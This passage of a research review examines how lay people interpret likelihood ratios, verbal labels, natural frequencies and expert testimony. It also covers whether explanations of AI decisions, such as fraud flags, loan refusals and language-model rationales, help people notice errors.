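Showing people the full scale halved the effect, probably because they could see that even the lowest label counts towards guilt. But a third of them still changed their estimates in the wrong direction, and the full scale did not bring estimates closer to Bayes' rule than the number alone did. Some of the 13% may not have been paying attention, as Morrison and colleagues suggest for similar results in online experiments.

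Verbal labels seemed to protect people from the prosecutor's fallacy in Thompson and Newman's experiment. Among participants who had read a verbal label, 26% accepted at least one of two statements containing the fallacy, compared with 78% of those who had read a match probability and 86% of those who had read a likelihood ratio. However, people tended to accept whichever false statement resembled the testimony they had read, and neither statement resembled a verbal label. The advantage largely disappeared in the 2021 experiment by Bali and others, where 84% of people who had seen a verbal label failed to reject the fallacy, compared with 74% for match probabilities and 93% for likelihood ratios.

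A verbal label also leaves out the comparison that gives a likelihood ratio its meaning. An expert could keep the comparison without the number by saying that the findings are slightly more probable if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. None of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues review tested this wording.

### Conversion charts and spoken explanations

If people cannot apply Bayes' rule, an expert could do the arithmetic for them. Dale Nance and Scott Morris tried this in two studies, published in 2002 and 2005, with former jurors and members of jury pools. Some participants received a likelihood ratio together with a chart that listed starting probabilities and the probability each should become. With a likelihood ratio of 25, the correct conversions include these:

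| Probability before the evidence | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 96% |

The chart did not help. In the 2002 study, the median effective likelihood ratio ranged from 4.5 to 9.0 across groups that saw the number alone and from 4.1 to 5.4 across groups that also saw the chart. In the 2005 study, where the likelihood ratio was much higher, the median was 7.0 with or without the chart. In the 2002 study, about 9% of people who saw the chart gave the answer that the prosecutor's fallacy implies, compared with 8% of those who saw only the likelihood ratio. Only 2% of those who heard a match probability gave that answer, but Nance and Morris had designed that testimony to discourage the fallacy.

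To use a chart like this, a juror has to put a number on everything else she knows about the case, find that number in the left column and then believe the number in the right column. Morrison and colleagues also blame the percentages, which hide the rule that the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. They recommend charts that use odds, so that every row would show the odds multiplied by 25.

Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, tested whether people understand likelihood ratios better when an expert explains them. Members of the public watched videos of an expert testifying about a comparison of voice recordings. He gave a likelihood ratio of either 30 or 3,000, and only some participants saw him explain what the number means and how to apply it. The researchers also varied the other evidence so that some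 participants would start out more suspicious than others. Each participant gave odds before and after the expert's testimony, and the researchers used these to calculate the participant's effective likelihood ratio.

Many participants initially said the speaker was equally likely to be the suspect or someone else. With these odds of 1, Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same answer, so these participants' results cannot be interpreted. Morrison and colleagues therefore report results that exclude such cases.

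| | With the explanation | Without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated by exactly the expert's number | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Gave the answer implied by the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

The explanation may have helped a few people, but only nine people in the two groups combined updated correctly, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in how often people committed the prosecutor's fallacy was also too small to be evidence of an improvement. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the results are not convincing evidence of better understanding.

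The test was strict. It counted participants as failing if they multiplied their odds by 25 when the expert said 30, or if they understood him perfectly but didn't trust voice comparison. The explanation also had two avoidable faults. Its example used a likelihood ratio of 4, so participants had to transfer the lesson to ratios of 30 or 3,000. Its first worked example started from odds of 1, where the fallacy gives the right answer, so some people may have learned the fallacy from it. One experiment with a flawed explanation does not show that explanations cannot work, but an agency should not assume that a paragraph about likelihood ratios will make its letter understandable.

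Teaching by example has worked for a simpler task. Fitzsimmons, Sidney and colleagues found that a worked example with number lines made adults more accurate at comparing two health risks (*Worked Examples and Number Lines Improve U.S. Adults’ Understanding of Health Risks*). Those adults only had to decide which ratio was larger, whereas Thompson's participants had to combine a ratio with their own beliefs about a case.

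### The Australian DNA tutorial

Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson (2010), in *Improving jury understanding and use of expert DNA evidence*, gave people a longer lesson. They first tested what jury-eligible Australians knew about DNA evidence. A week or two later, 470 of them served individually as mock jurors in an online trial of about 35 minutes, presented with narration and photographs of actors. The trial was based on the transcript of a real homicide case with weak circumstantial evidence.

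Six of the seven groups received an 18-minute tutorial on DNA profiling and random match probabilities as part of the expert's evidence. The tutorial began with simple facts and moved to harder ones. Some groups only heard it, and others also saw visual aids. In half of these six groups, the judge introduced the expert as court-appointed, and in the other half the prosecution called him. The seventh group learned that the DNA tests were inconclusive.

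Participants answered 24% of the multiple-choice questions correctly before the trial and 61% after the tutorial, and they could apply what they had learned to new questions. They learned more with visual aids than from speech alone, although they gained most on the simpler material. People with less formal education knew less at the start and learned less.

The visual aids also affected verdicts. Among people who only heard the expert, those who knew less about DNA were more likely to convict than those who knew more. This difference disappeared among people who also saw the visual aids.

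This result is much better than those for charts and short explanations, but it measures something different, because a multiple-choice test can show that a juror knows what a random match probability is without showing that she gives it the right weight. Trust in DNA evidence fell as knowledge rose, which could mean that people had become more discerning or merely more sceptical. It is unclear which, because no group saw a flawed DNA analysis. Participants also judged their own learning poorly, and those who found the evidence easier to understand had learned less.

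### Whole reports and excerpts

In most of these experiments, participants read a brief summary of the expert's evidence. Bali and Martire (2025) instead gave mock jurors an entire expert report. Depending on the version, its conclusion was a match probability of 1 in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the phrase "strong support" or a categorical statement. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much weight they would give the report in deciding whether the suspect was guilty. The format made no significant difference to these ratings.

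Excerpts may exaggerate the effect of format because the conclusion is almost all that participants see. A full report also covers the examiner's training, the method, its error rate and its limitations, and any of these could outweigh the wording of the conclusion. Some earlier experiments, including the one by Bali and others in 2021, also showed each participant several formats, which made the differences easier to notice.

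This result cannot show that people understand likelihood ratios as well as simpler categorical conclusions. Kennedy and Champod (2026) read it that way in *Current state*, a paper on how DNA scientists report and testify, and take it as support for using likelihood ratios. But participants said how much weight they gave the report, and a person can give a report a weight of 70 without knowing what a likelihood ratio is. If people give a categorical conclusion the same weight as a likelihood ratio of 1,000, they may also have missed that the categorical conclusion claims certainty. And the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a small one.

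A benefit letter could be more like an excerpt than an expert report. If it tells a claimant in one sentence how reliable the system is but doesn't explain how the system works, the wording of that sentence could matter as much as it did in the earlier experiments.

### Evidence from health communication

Doctors and public health agencies also have to explain probabilities to lay people, and researchers have tested far more formats in health than in law. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compares 35 existing recommendations for patient decision aids with evidence from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review with 1,119 findings from 316 papers.

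The review found strong evidence for graphics that show a part and the whole together, such as an icon array (a grid of 100 small figures in which, say, 31 are shaded). It also found strong evidence that people calculate better when all the numbers have the same denominator, such as 5 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200 and 1 in 50. The review supports warnings against verbal probability terms and against the "1 in X" form, which makes a risk seem larger than the equivalent percentage does.

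This agrees with the research on jurors in two ways. First, words alone did badly in both fields. Second, if "1 in 1,000" makes an event seem more probable, it should also make a coincidental DNA match seem more probable and the evidence seem weaker, as Koehler found.

Ancker, Benda and colleagues, in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found that icon arrays showing only the affected people also change how large a probability seems. Anecdotes have an effect too, as does describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary on the same review, gives agencies no support for using animation to solve the problem.

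Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues agree with the earlier recommendations that no single format is best for every purpose. A format that helps people calculate may not give them an accurate impression of how large a risk is. Medical decisions also differ from contested ones, because a patient usually wants to know her own risk, while a claimant or juror has to judge whether somebody else's accusation is right.

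### An AI fraud flag in different formats

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to look for fraud among 100,000 claimants, of whom 500 commit it. The system flags 450 of the 500. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 honest claimants. The agency could describe its performance truthfully in any of these ways:

| Format | Statement | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The system classifies 99% of claimants correctly | 99% of flags are right |
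| Probability | An honest claimant has a 1% chance of a flag | A flagged claimant has a 1% chance of being honest |
| Likelihood ratio | A flag is 90 times more probable for a fraudulent claimant than for an honest one | A flagged claimant is 90 times more likely to be fraudulent than honest |
| Verbal label | A flag gives moderate support for fraud | Most flagged claimants are probably fraudulent |
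| Natural frequencies | Of the 1,445 claimants flagged, 450 commit fraud and 995 do not | The same odds apply to every flagged claimant |

Only the last statement directly gives the share of flags that are right, about 31%. Readers can get the same figure from the likelihood ratio, but they must know that the prior odds are 1 to 199, multiply them by 90 and convert the result to a percentage.

A notice based on the better-supported formats might read as follows:

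> Out of 100,000 people who claim this benefit, about 500 commit fraud. Our system flags 450 of them. It also flags 995 people who have done nothing wrong. So about 31 of every 100 people it flags have committed fraud, and about 69 have not.

An icon array of 100 figures with 31 shaded could go next to the notice. The notice gives the result of the last calculation because most people in the 2017 meta-analysis could not work it out, even with natural frequencies. This notice illustrates a format and has not been tested.

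Natural frequencies become awkward when there are several checks in a row. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, call them the gold standard for understanding a single medical test but suggest that they may suit a sequence of tests less well. Suppose a second check flags 80% of the fraudulent people on the agency's list and 10% of the honest ones. The agency has to count again and gets about 360 fraudulent and 100 honest claimants, so about 78% of those who fail both checks have committed fraud. With likelihood ratios, it would only have to multiply the odds of fraud by 8. A letter could still give just the final count.

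The 31% figure is useful mainly to an official deciding whether to suspend a payment. A flagged claimant already knows whether she has committed fraud, and she cannot learn from the figure what the system got wrong in her case. It may still help her argue that a flag alone does not justify suspending her payment.

The calculation also requires the agency to know how much fraud there is, which is difficult because undetected fraud does not appear in its records. If 2,000 of the 100,000 claimants were committing fraud, a system with the same error rates would flag 1,800 of them and 980 honest people, so about 65% of flags would be right. Instead of relying on such an estimate, the agency could investigate a random sample of flagged cases before acting on any of them, and tell claimants how many turned out to be fraud.

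## Can jurors tell a sound expert study from a flawed one?

People without scientific training notice some flaws in an expert's research but miss others. In two mock jury experiments, participants rated a study with no control group lower than a sound one, but did not clearly mark down studies with two subtler flaws. Most participants could report the facts that made those studies flawed, so they seem to have had trouble seeing why the facts mattered. An expert's credentials, manner and clarity also influence jurors, although they affect opinions of the expert more consistently than they affect verdicts.

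### Three flaws in a study of children's memory

In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010), 223 adults in southern California read a 16-page summary of a trial in which a ten-year-old girl accuses her stepfather of sexual abuse. A psychologist testifies for the defence about his own research on suggestive questioning. In his study, a medical student gives 200 children a health check, and a research assistant posing as a nurse then interviews them about it.

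In the sound version, half of the children get neutral questions and half get suggestive ones. Both sets cover the same mix of details, and the assistant does not know what result the psychologist expects. The other versions each contain one flaw:

- Missing control group: the assistant asks every child suggestive questions, so no one can tell how many mistakes the children would have made with neutral ones.
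- Confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result): the neutral questions cover only the main events and the suggestive ones only minor details.
- Experimenter bias: the assistant knows the expected result and could steer the children towards it without meaning to.

Each participant read one version and rated the quality of the expert's evidence on a seven-point scale. The sound study received higher ratings than the one with no control group. Ratings of the other two flawed studies did not differ significantly from those of the sound one.

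Those ratings did not differ significantly from ratings of the study with no control group either, so people may have marked the studies down a little. The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference but could easily have missed a small one. The missing control group did not change how credible people found the child or how they rated the police interview, which suggests that they were judging the study rather than becoming sceptical of everything.

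McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez found the same pattern in 2009 with 248 jury-eligible adults and a different case, in which a woman claimed that her work environment was hostile. Her expert had studied whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. Participants gave the evidence and the expert lower ratings when the study had no comparison group because all the men had seen such advertisements. Participants did not lower their ratings when a different woman had interviewed each group of men, or when the interviewer knew which advertisements the men had seen. None of the flaws changed verdicts in either experiment.

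Even the result for control groups is not fully consistent. Hans cites Levett and Kovera's experiment as evidence that mock jurors recognised a difference in quality. According to McAuliff and Duckworth, the effect was only marginally significant and appeared only when an opposing expert had criticised the method.

### Knowing the fact and seeing the flaw

McAuliff and Duckworth also checked whether participants had taken in the relevant fact, for example by asking them whether the research assistant knew the study's purpose and expected findings.

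| Flaw in the study | Participants who identified the relevant fact | Rating compared with the sound study |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | 93% | Lower |
| Confound | 86% | No significant difference |
| Experimenter bias | 90% | No significant difference |

Each question had two possible answers, so participants who guessed would have been right about half the time, and the question pointed to the feature that mattered. Even so, most participants had the information they needed. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only those who had answered these questions correctly, they found the same pattern.

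McAuliff and Duckworth think that confounds and experimenter bias are harder to understand and require more knowledge of research methods. But in a survey that Hans cites, 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group.

A related interpretation is that something missing can be easier to notice than a subtle flaw in something present. A reader who is told that suggestive questions led to many mistakes can notice a missing control group just by asking "compared with what?", a question people get plenty of practice asking in everyday life. To see the confound, she has to notice that the two groups differed in two ways and then realise that either difference could have caused the mistakes. Experimenter bias is even harder to notice, because the interview may look proper and the reader has to know that expectations can influence an interviewer.

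Neither experiment tested this interpretation. A simpler one is that participants may have marked down the missing control group because it was the most serious flaw. A study with no control group cannot show that suggestive questions cause more mistakes than neutral ones, whereas a study whose interviewer knows the expected result might still be roughly right.

If the interpretation is correct, it applies only to items the reader expects to see, and HMRC's claimants did not know to expect the payroll check.

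### Who notices more

Some people enjoy difficult thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. McAuliff (2000), in *Juror need for cognition and sensitivity to methodological flaws in expert evidence*, tested its effect in an experiment with 162 people reporting for jury duty in South Florida. Those high in need for cognition rated the expert's evidence more favourably, and found the defendant liable more often, when her study had a control group than when it did not. Those low in need for cognition did not distinguish between the two versions.

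McAuliff and Kovera reported the same result in 2008. Their article probably describes the same experiment, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Researchers in this field usually divide participants at the middle score, so a person who counts as "high" in one sample might count as "low" in another.

In another experiment, McAuliff gave 252 jurors a study that was sound, had a confound or allowed experimenter bias. He also made the study's sample either small or large. Neither the flaws nor the sample size affected the jurors' judgements.

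Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) found in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* that lay people trust research more when its sample is larger. Participants read short criminal cases in which a lawyer cites research on false memories, then rated their confidence in the research from 0 to 100. Some of the cited studies were preregistered, which means that their researchers had published the plan beforehand. Others were replications, which repeat earlier work, or meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. Wiechert and colleagues ran the same two experiments with lay people and with people who had doctorates, with about 90 participants in each group.

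| Feature of the research | Average confidence, lay people | Average confidence, people with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 participants, then about 1,000 (first experiment) | 53, then 68 | 43, then 70 |
| Not described as preregistered, then preregistered | 60, then 60 | 55, then 58 |
| Single study, replication, meta-analysis | No difference | 57, 62, 64 |

All participants had read a glossary of these terms and had to pass a comprehension test to continue. Lay people still gave no extra credit to replications or meta-analyses, so knowing what the terms meant was not enough to change their judgement. Their indifference to preregistration is easier to defend, because a vague preregistered plan gives little protection against bias.

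The two results on sample size may differ because the evidence was presented differently. McAuliff's jurors each read about a single study, while participants in the 2026 experiments each read four or six summaries, so they could compare a sample of 10 with one of 1,000. A claimant with a single letter is closer to the position of McAuliff's jurors.

None of the features in the table changed how guilty people thought the suspect was. Lay people's average guilt rating was about 50 out of 100 in both experiments. Wiechert and colleagues conclude that recognising good research may not be enough to affect a later decision. The cases may also have given people little reason to change their minds, because even strong evidence that suggestive questions can distort memory does not show that a particular witness was wrong.

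### Credentials and technical language

According to a common theory of persuasion, people examine an argument closely when they are willing and able. Otherwise they rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Jurors are usually willing, so *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested what happens when complex testimony makes them less able to examine it closely.

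In the experiment, 54 mock jurors watched a one-hour video of a trial in which a man claims that industrial chemicals called PCBs gave him cancer. His expert testified in either technical or plain language. For example, he said that animals exposed to PCBs had either "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy" or liver disease and diseases of the immune system. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The expert also had either impressive credentials, with degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer, or more modest ones. The defendant company's expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language.

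The mock jurors then estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the man's cancer. These are the averages:

| Language of the man's expert | Impressive credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 96% | 49% |
| Plain | 53% | 70% |

Credentials made a significant difference only when the language was technical. The expert with impressive credentials was also much more convincing when using technical language than plain language, although the content was the same. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that the credentials may have discouraged jurors from examining the argument, so that impressive-sounding words added to the effect.

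The verdicts are weaker evidence. When the expert used technical language, 91% of mock jurors found for the man if the expert's credentials were impressive and 64% if they were modest. Those percentages represent only about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues used Fisher's exact test and report a p-value of 0.001, but the test gives about 0.18 for those counts. A difference at least this large would therefore arise nearly one time in five even if credentials had no effect.

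Real juries seem to rely on credentials less than this experiment might suggest. The Arizona jurors rarely asked experts about their qualifications. Hans adds that judges and juries disagree about as often in simple trials as in complex ones. If juries lost track of difficult evidence, they should disagree with the judge more often in complex trials. However, judges and juries could agree because both missed the same flaw. Judges in one survey were as likely to admit flawed research as sound research, according to Kovera's *Expert Evidence*.

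The evidence that jurors rely on publication status is inconsistent. In a 1999 experiment by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, mock jurors treated publication as a sign of a study's quality, but McAuliff and Kovera did not find this in 2008. In McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, publication made a difference only when the defense expert's study had no control group. Participants then thought the defendant more likely to be guilty if the study had been published in a peer-reviewed journal. This effect appeared on only one measure, so it may not be reliable.

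### Likeability and the quality of an expert

Younan and Martire (2021) argue in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* that many earlier experiments gave people too little information to judge an expert properly. They use a list of eight relevant attributes: the scientific validity of the field, the expert's training in that field, training in the specialty, record of accuracy, a clear opinion with its limits stated, supporting evidence, agreement with other experts, and trustworthiness.

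In earlier work, Martire, Edmond and colleagues gave participants information on all eight attributes of an expert who identifies people by how they walk. Participants found the high-quality expert more persuasive than the low-quality one. The expert's track record, impartiality and agreement with other experts influenced them most.

Younan and Martire then tested whether likeability still matters when people have all this information. Across two experiments, 456 participants chose between a death sentence and life in prison for a convicted murderer. A psychologist testified that the murderer was likely to be violent again. The high-quality expert had interviewed him for 15 hours, used a validated method and had independent specialists check the conclusion. The low-quality expert had spent 30 minutes with him, altered the method and had a law enforcement official working on the same case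 check the conclusion.

The likeable expert was friendly and modest, while the dislikeable one was arrogant and condescending. The second experiment also had a neutral version. Participants in that experiment gave these average ratings of persuasiveness out of 100:

| Manner of the expert | High-quality evidence | Low-quality evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 81 | 67 |
| Neutral | 84 | 63 |
| Dislikeable | 69 | 53 |

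People rated the better evidence higher whatever the expert's manner. But arrogance lowered an expert's rating about as much as poor evidence did. The dislikeable expert with good evidence scored 69, almost the same as the likeable expert with bad evidence. Friendly experts were rated no higher than neutral ones.

These results are more encouraging than those on confounds and experimenter bias, but the task was easier. The low-quality expert was worse on all eight attributes, and the testimony described each weakness openly. Participants also rated each attribute before they rated the expert's persuasiveness, so the questionnaire may have worked as a checklist. Neither the quality of the evidence nor the expert's manner significantly affected the sentences participants chose, even though their instructions meant that better evidence that the man was dangerous should have led to more death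 sentences.

### Satisfying explanations

Jurors who cannot check whether an explanation is correct can still say how satisfying they find it. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) examined the role of satisfaction in three mock jury studies with 1,853 participants in total. In each, participants read about a murder trial in which an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door belonged to the defendant.

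People who found the explanation more satisfying also thought the expert had more expertise and were more likely to vote guilty. Each extra point on the seven-point satisfaction scale went with 88% higher odds of a guilty vote in the first study, 53% in the second and 44% in the third. Experts with a doctorate got higher ratings for expertise than those with only a bachelor's degree, but the degree did not significantly affect verdicts in any of the studies. These studies provide much more evidence than the PCB experiment, but they compared levels of degree rather than the prestige of universities, and did not vary how technical the testimony was.

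The correlations cannot show that a satisfying explanation persuades people, because participants gave their verdict before they rated the explanation. Those who had voted guilty may have rated the testimony more favorably because it supported their vote.

The third study tested the effect directly. Its 738 participants each read one of two transcripts in which the expert reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. The expert spoke clearly and confidently in one, and was hesitant and casual in the other, with "like" scattered through the answers. The clearer version scored 6.1 for satisfaction and the other 5.7, a small difference. It also raised ratings of the expert's expertise, but had no significant overall effect on verdicts. Gittings and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which the clearer version raised perceived expertise and people who perceived more expertise voted guilty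 more often, but the link between perceived expertise and verdicts is also only a correlation.

Jurors have reason to value clarity, because they cannot assess an argument they cannot follow. But a clear explanation may satisfy them enough that they stop looking for faults. These studies did not test this, because the DNA evidence was equally good in both versions. In the Australian DNA tutorial, however, participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to how much they had learned.

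### From expert witnesses to AI records

All of these experiments used human experts, and the results may not carry over to software, because a program has no personal manner for readers to dislike and some readers distrust computers from the start. Still, a claimant who cannot follow a technical account of an AI decision has to judge it by something else. She might rely on the agency's name, a phrase such as "validated model" or, as the mock jurors in the PCB case seem to have done, the technical language itself.

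Plain language would remove that problem but could create another. Language models can write fluent, confident explanations whether or not the decision was sound, and a reader may take good writing as a sign that someone has checked the decision. An agency would not discover this by asking people whether its letters were clear and helpful. It would have to give some readers a letter about a wrong decision and see whether they notice the error.

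McAuliff and Duckworth's memory questions suggest an inexpensive change to try, which is to explain what a flaw could lead to as well as the flaw itself. Their participants knew that the interviewer expected a particular result, but that fact did not clearly lower their opinion of the study. Similarly, if HMRC had told claimants that its flight data came from details airlines send before departure, many would not have seen the problem. It would probably help more to add, "This means our records may show you on a flight that you did not take."

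## Do explanations help lay people notice that an AI decision is wrong?

In most experiments, explanations have not made lay people much better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, and they have often led people to accept more wrong answers. Explanations have helped most when they made checking an answer easier than working it out. An explanation of a decision about a person rarely makes checking that easy for someone unfamiliar with the case, though a list of the facts behind the decision might do so for the person those facts describe.

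### The standard experiment

Most of this research comes from explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show why a model produced a result. The usual experiment compares one group that decides alone, another that sees an AI's answer, and a third that sees the answer with an explanation.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested this with 300 lay people in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Each participant read a few facts about each of 50 real people and predicted either whether a defendant had reoffended within two years or whether someone had a high income. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to produce the AI's prediction.

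Participants judged income more accurately with the AI's prediction than without it, but the explanation made no significant further difference. Neither the prediction nor the explanation significantly improved their accuracy on reoffending. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and the explanation did not significantly change how well they could tell.

Experiments testing whether explanations help need a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help, and found that the AI was usually far more accurate than the participants. In one experiment, people sorting genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by always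 agreeing with it.

An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI will still raise their accuracy whenever the AI is better at the task than they are. Researchers therefore count how often people reject wrong answers separately from how often they accept right ones.

### One loan refusal explained in five ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants and approves those who score 600 or more. Dana scores 560, and the bank refuses her. Her file shows three missed payments, but they belong to someone else with a similar name. The bank could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

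| Explanation | What Dana might read | Error it could expose | What it would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor weights | Starting score: 640. Three missed payments: −70. Income: −30. Six years at one address: +20 | A wrong fact, or a factor that should not count | Whether the weights are reasonable, and any relevant fact the model ignores |
| Counterfactual | With no missed payments, you would have scored 630 and received the loan | A mistake in the fact it mentions | Mistakes in the facts it leaves out |
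| Similar past cases | Of the 20 past borrowers most like you, 11 did not repay | A poor comparison, such as borrowers with much larger debts | How the bank chose the cases |
| Stated confidence | The model is 65% sure that you would not repay | No particular error, though a low figure is a reason to look again | The facts used, and any mistake the model makes confidently |
| Written rationale from a language model | Your recent payment history suggests that your finances are under strain | A false or contradictory statement | Whether the scoring model used these reasons at all |

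Dana could spot the mistake at once from the factor weights or the counterfactual, because she knows she has not missed a payment. The written rationale might make her suspicious. The similar cases and the confidence figure would not help, and the false record could even raise the model's confidence figure.

Now suppose the missed payments are hers, but the model gives them too much weight and she would have repaid the loan. None of the five explanations would show that the refusal was wrong. Even the past cases include only people the bank lent to, and nobody knows how many of those it refused would have repaid.

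In most of the experiments, as in this second situation, the AI has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion, and participants are judging strangers. The results are therefore a better guide to what an official can do with an explanation than to what Dana can do with one.

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) compared two kinds of explanation in an online experiment. The 559 participants estimated how likely each of 30 defendants was to commit another crime before trial. Some saw only the defendant's profile, and others also saw a model's risk score. The remaining groups saw the score with either a list of the factors that raised or lowered it, or three counterfactuals, which were examples of changes to the profile that would have reversed the model's prediction. Each kind of explanation improved some aspects of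 how participants judged the model, but neither made participants' own predictions more accurate, fair and reliable overall.

A counterfactual might do little to help lay people notice that a decision is wrong. If they are told that a defendant with fewer convictions would have scored lower, they learn something about how the model works, but not whether this defendant will commit another crime.

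### Early results

Bansal and colleagues chose an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so that people had a chance to improve on it. Across their experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

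People judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's confidence figure without an explanation, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so these effects nearly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by a person did not improve accuracy significantly more than highlights chosen by software.

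Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. People working alone got most of those reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the AI make such obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what happens when people can see exactly how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula itself. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

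When the model's answer was too high, people who could see its formula corrected the answer less than people who could not. Those who saw a version with only two factors understood the model well enough to predict its answers better than anyone else, but they still did not notice the error.

The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In their last experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A short warning about the case helped people catch the mistake more than a complete and faithful account of the model did.

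### Fluent rationales for wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to the justifications language models usually add to their answers. They gave 308 participants eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants also saw responses from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. They could open any source it linked to, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet themselves.

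Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Links to sources worked better, since they reduced agreement with wrong answers and increased agreement with right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did.

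Persuasive language does not seem to be necessary. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some also saw the model's explanation, which the researchers had told it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

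None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. However, people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an unplanned analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Explanations meant to be extremely persuasive had less effect, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Neutral explanations may therefore mislead people more than overtly persuasive ones.

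In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates AI answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

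Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the working text that the model produced before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw arguments that a different model had written afterwards. One of them saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity, d′ |
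|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 |
| Argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |

The last column is calculated from the two acceptance rates, with each rejected wrong answer counted as a correct flag. Every group did far worse than Reader B, whose d′ was 1.53 in the example of 100 decision records.

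Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures do not support this very well. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, but the same share of wrong ones. Only the argument in favour increased acceptance of wrong answers, by four percentage points. Each figure for wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

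People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but the same caution applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) provides some support for showing such arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the language model's own guess was wrong.

One recent experiment had much better results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering LSAT questions were right 72.5% of the time with an AI's answer and a language model's explanation, compared with 48.5% with the answer alone. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. People also corrected the AI's mistakes most often when they had the language model's explanations, but even then they corrected fewer than half.

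This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations did not help with LSAT questions. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, which may have been too short to help anyone work through the problem. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of a longer explanation against the text. A reader can't do this when predicting whether a stranger will repay a loan.

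### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, finding a way through a large maze is slow, but if an AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the route crosses a wall.

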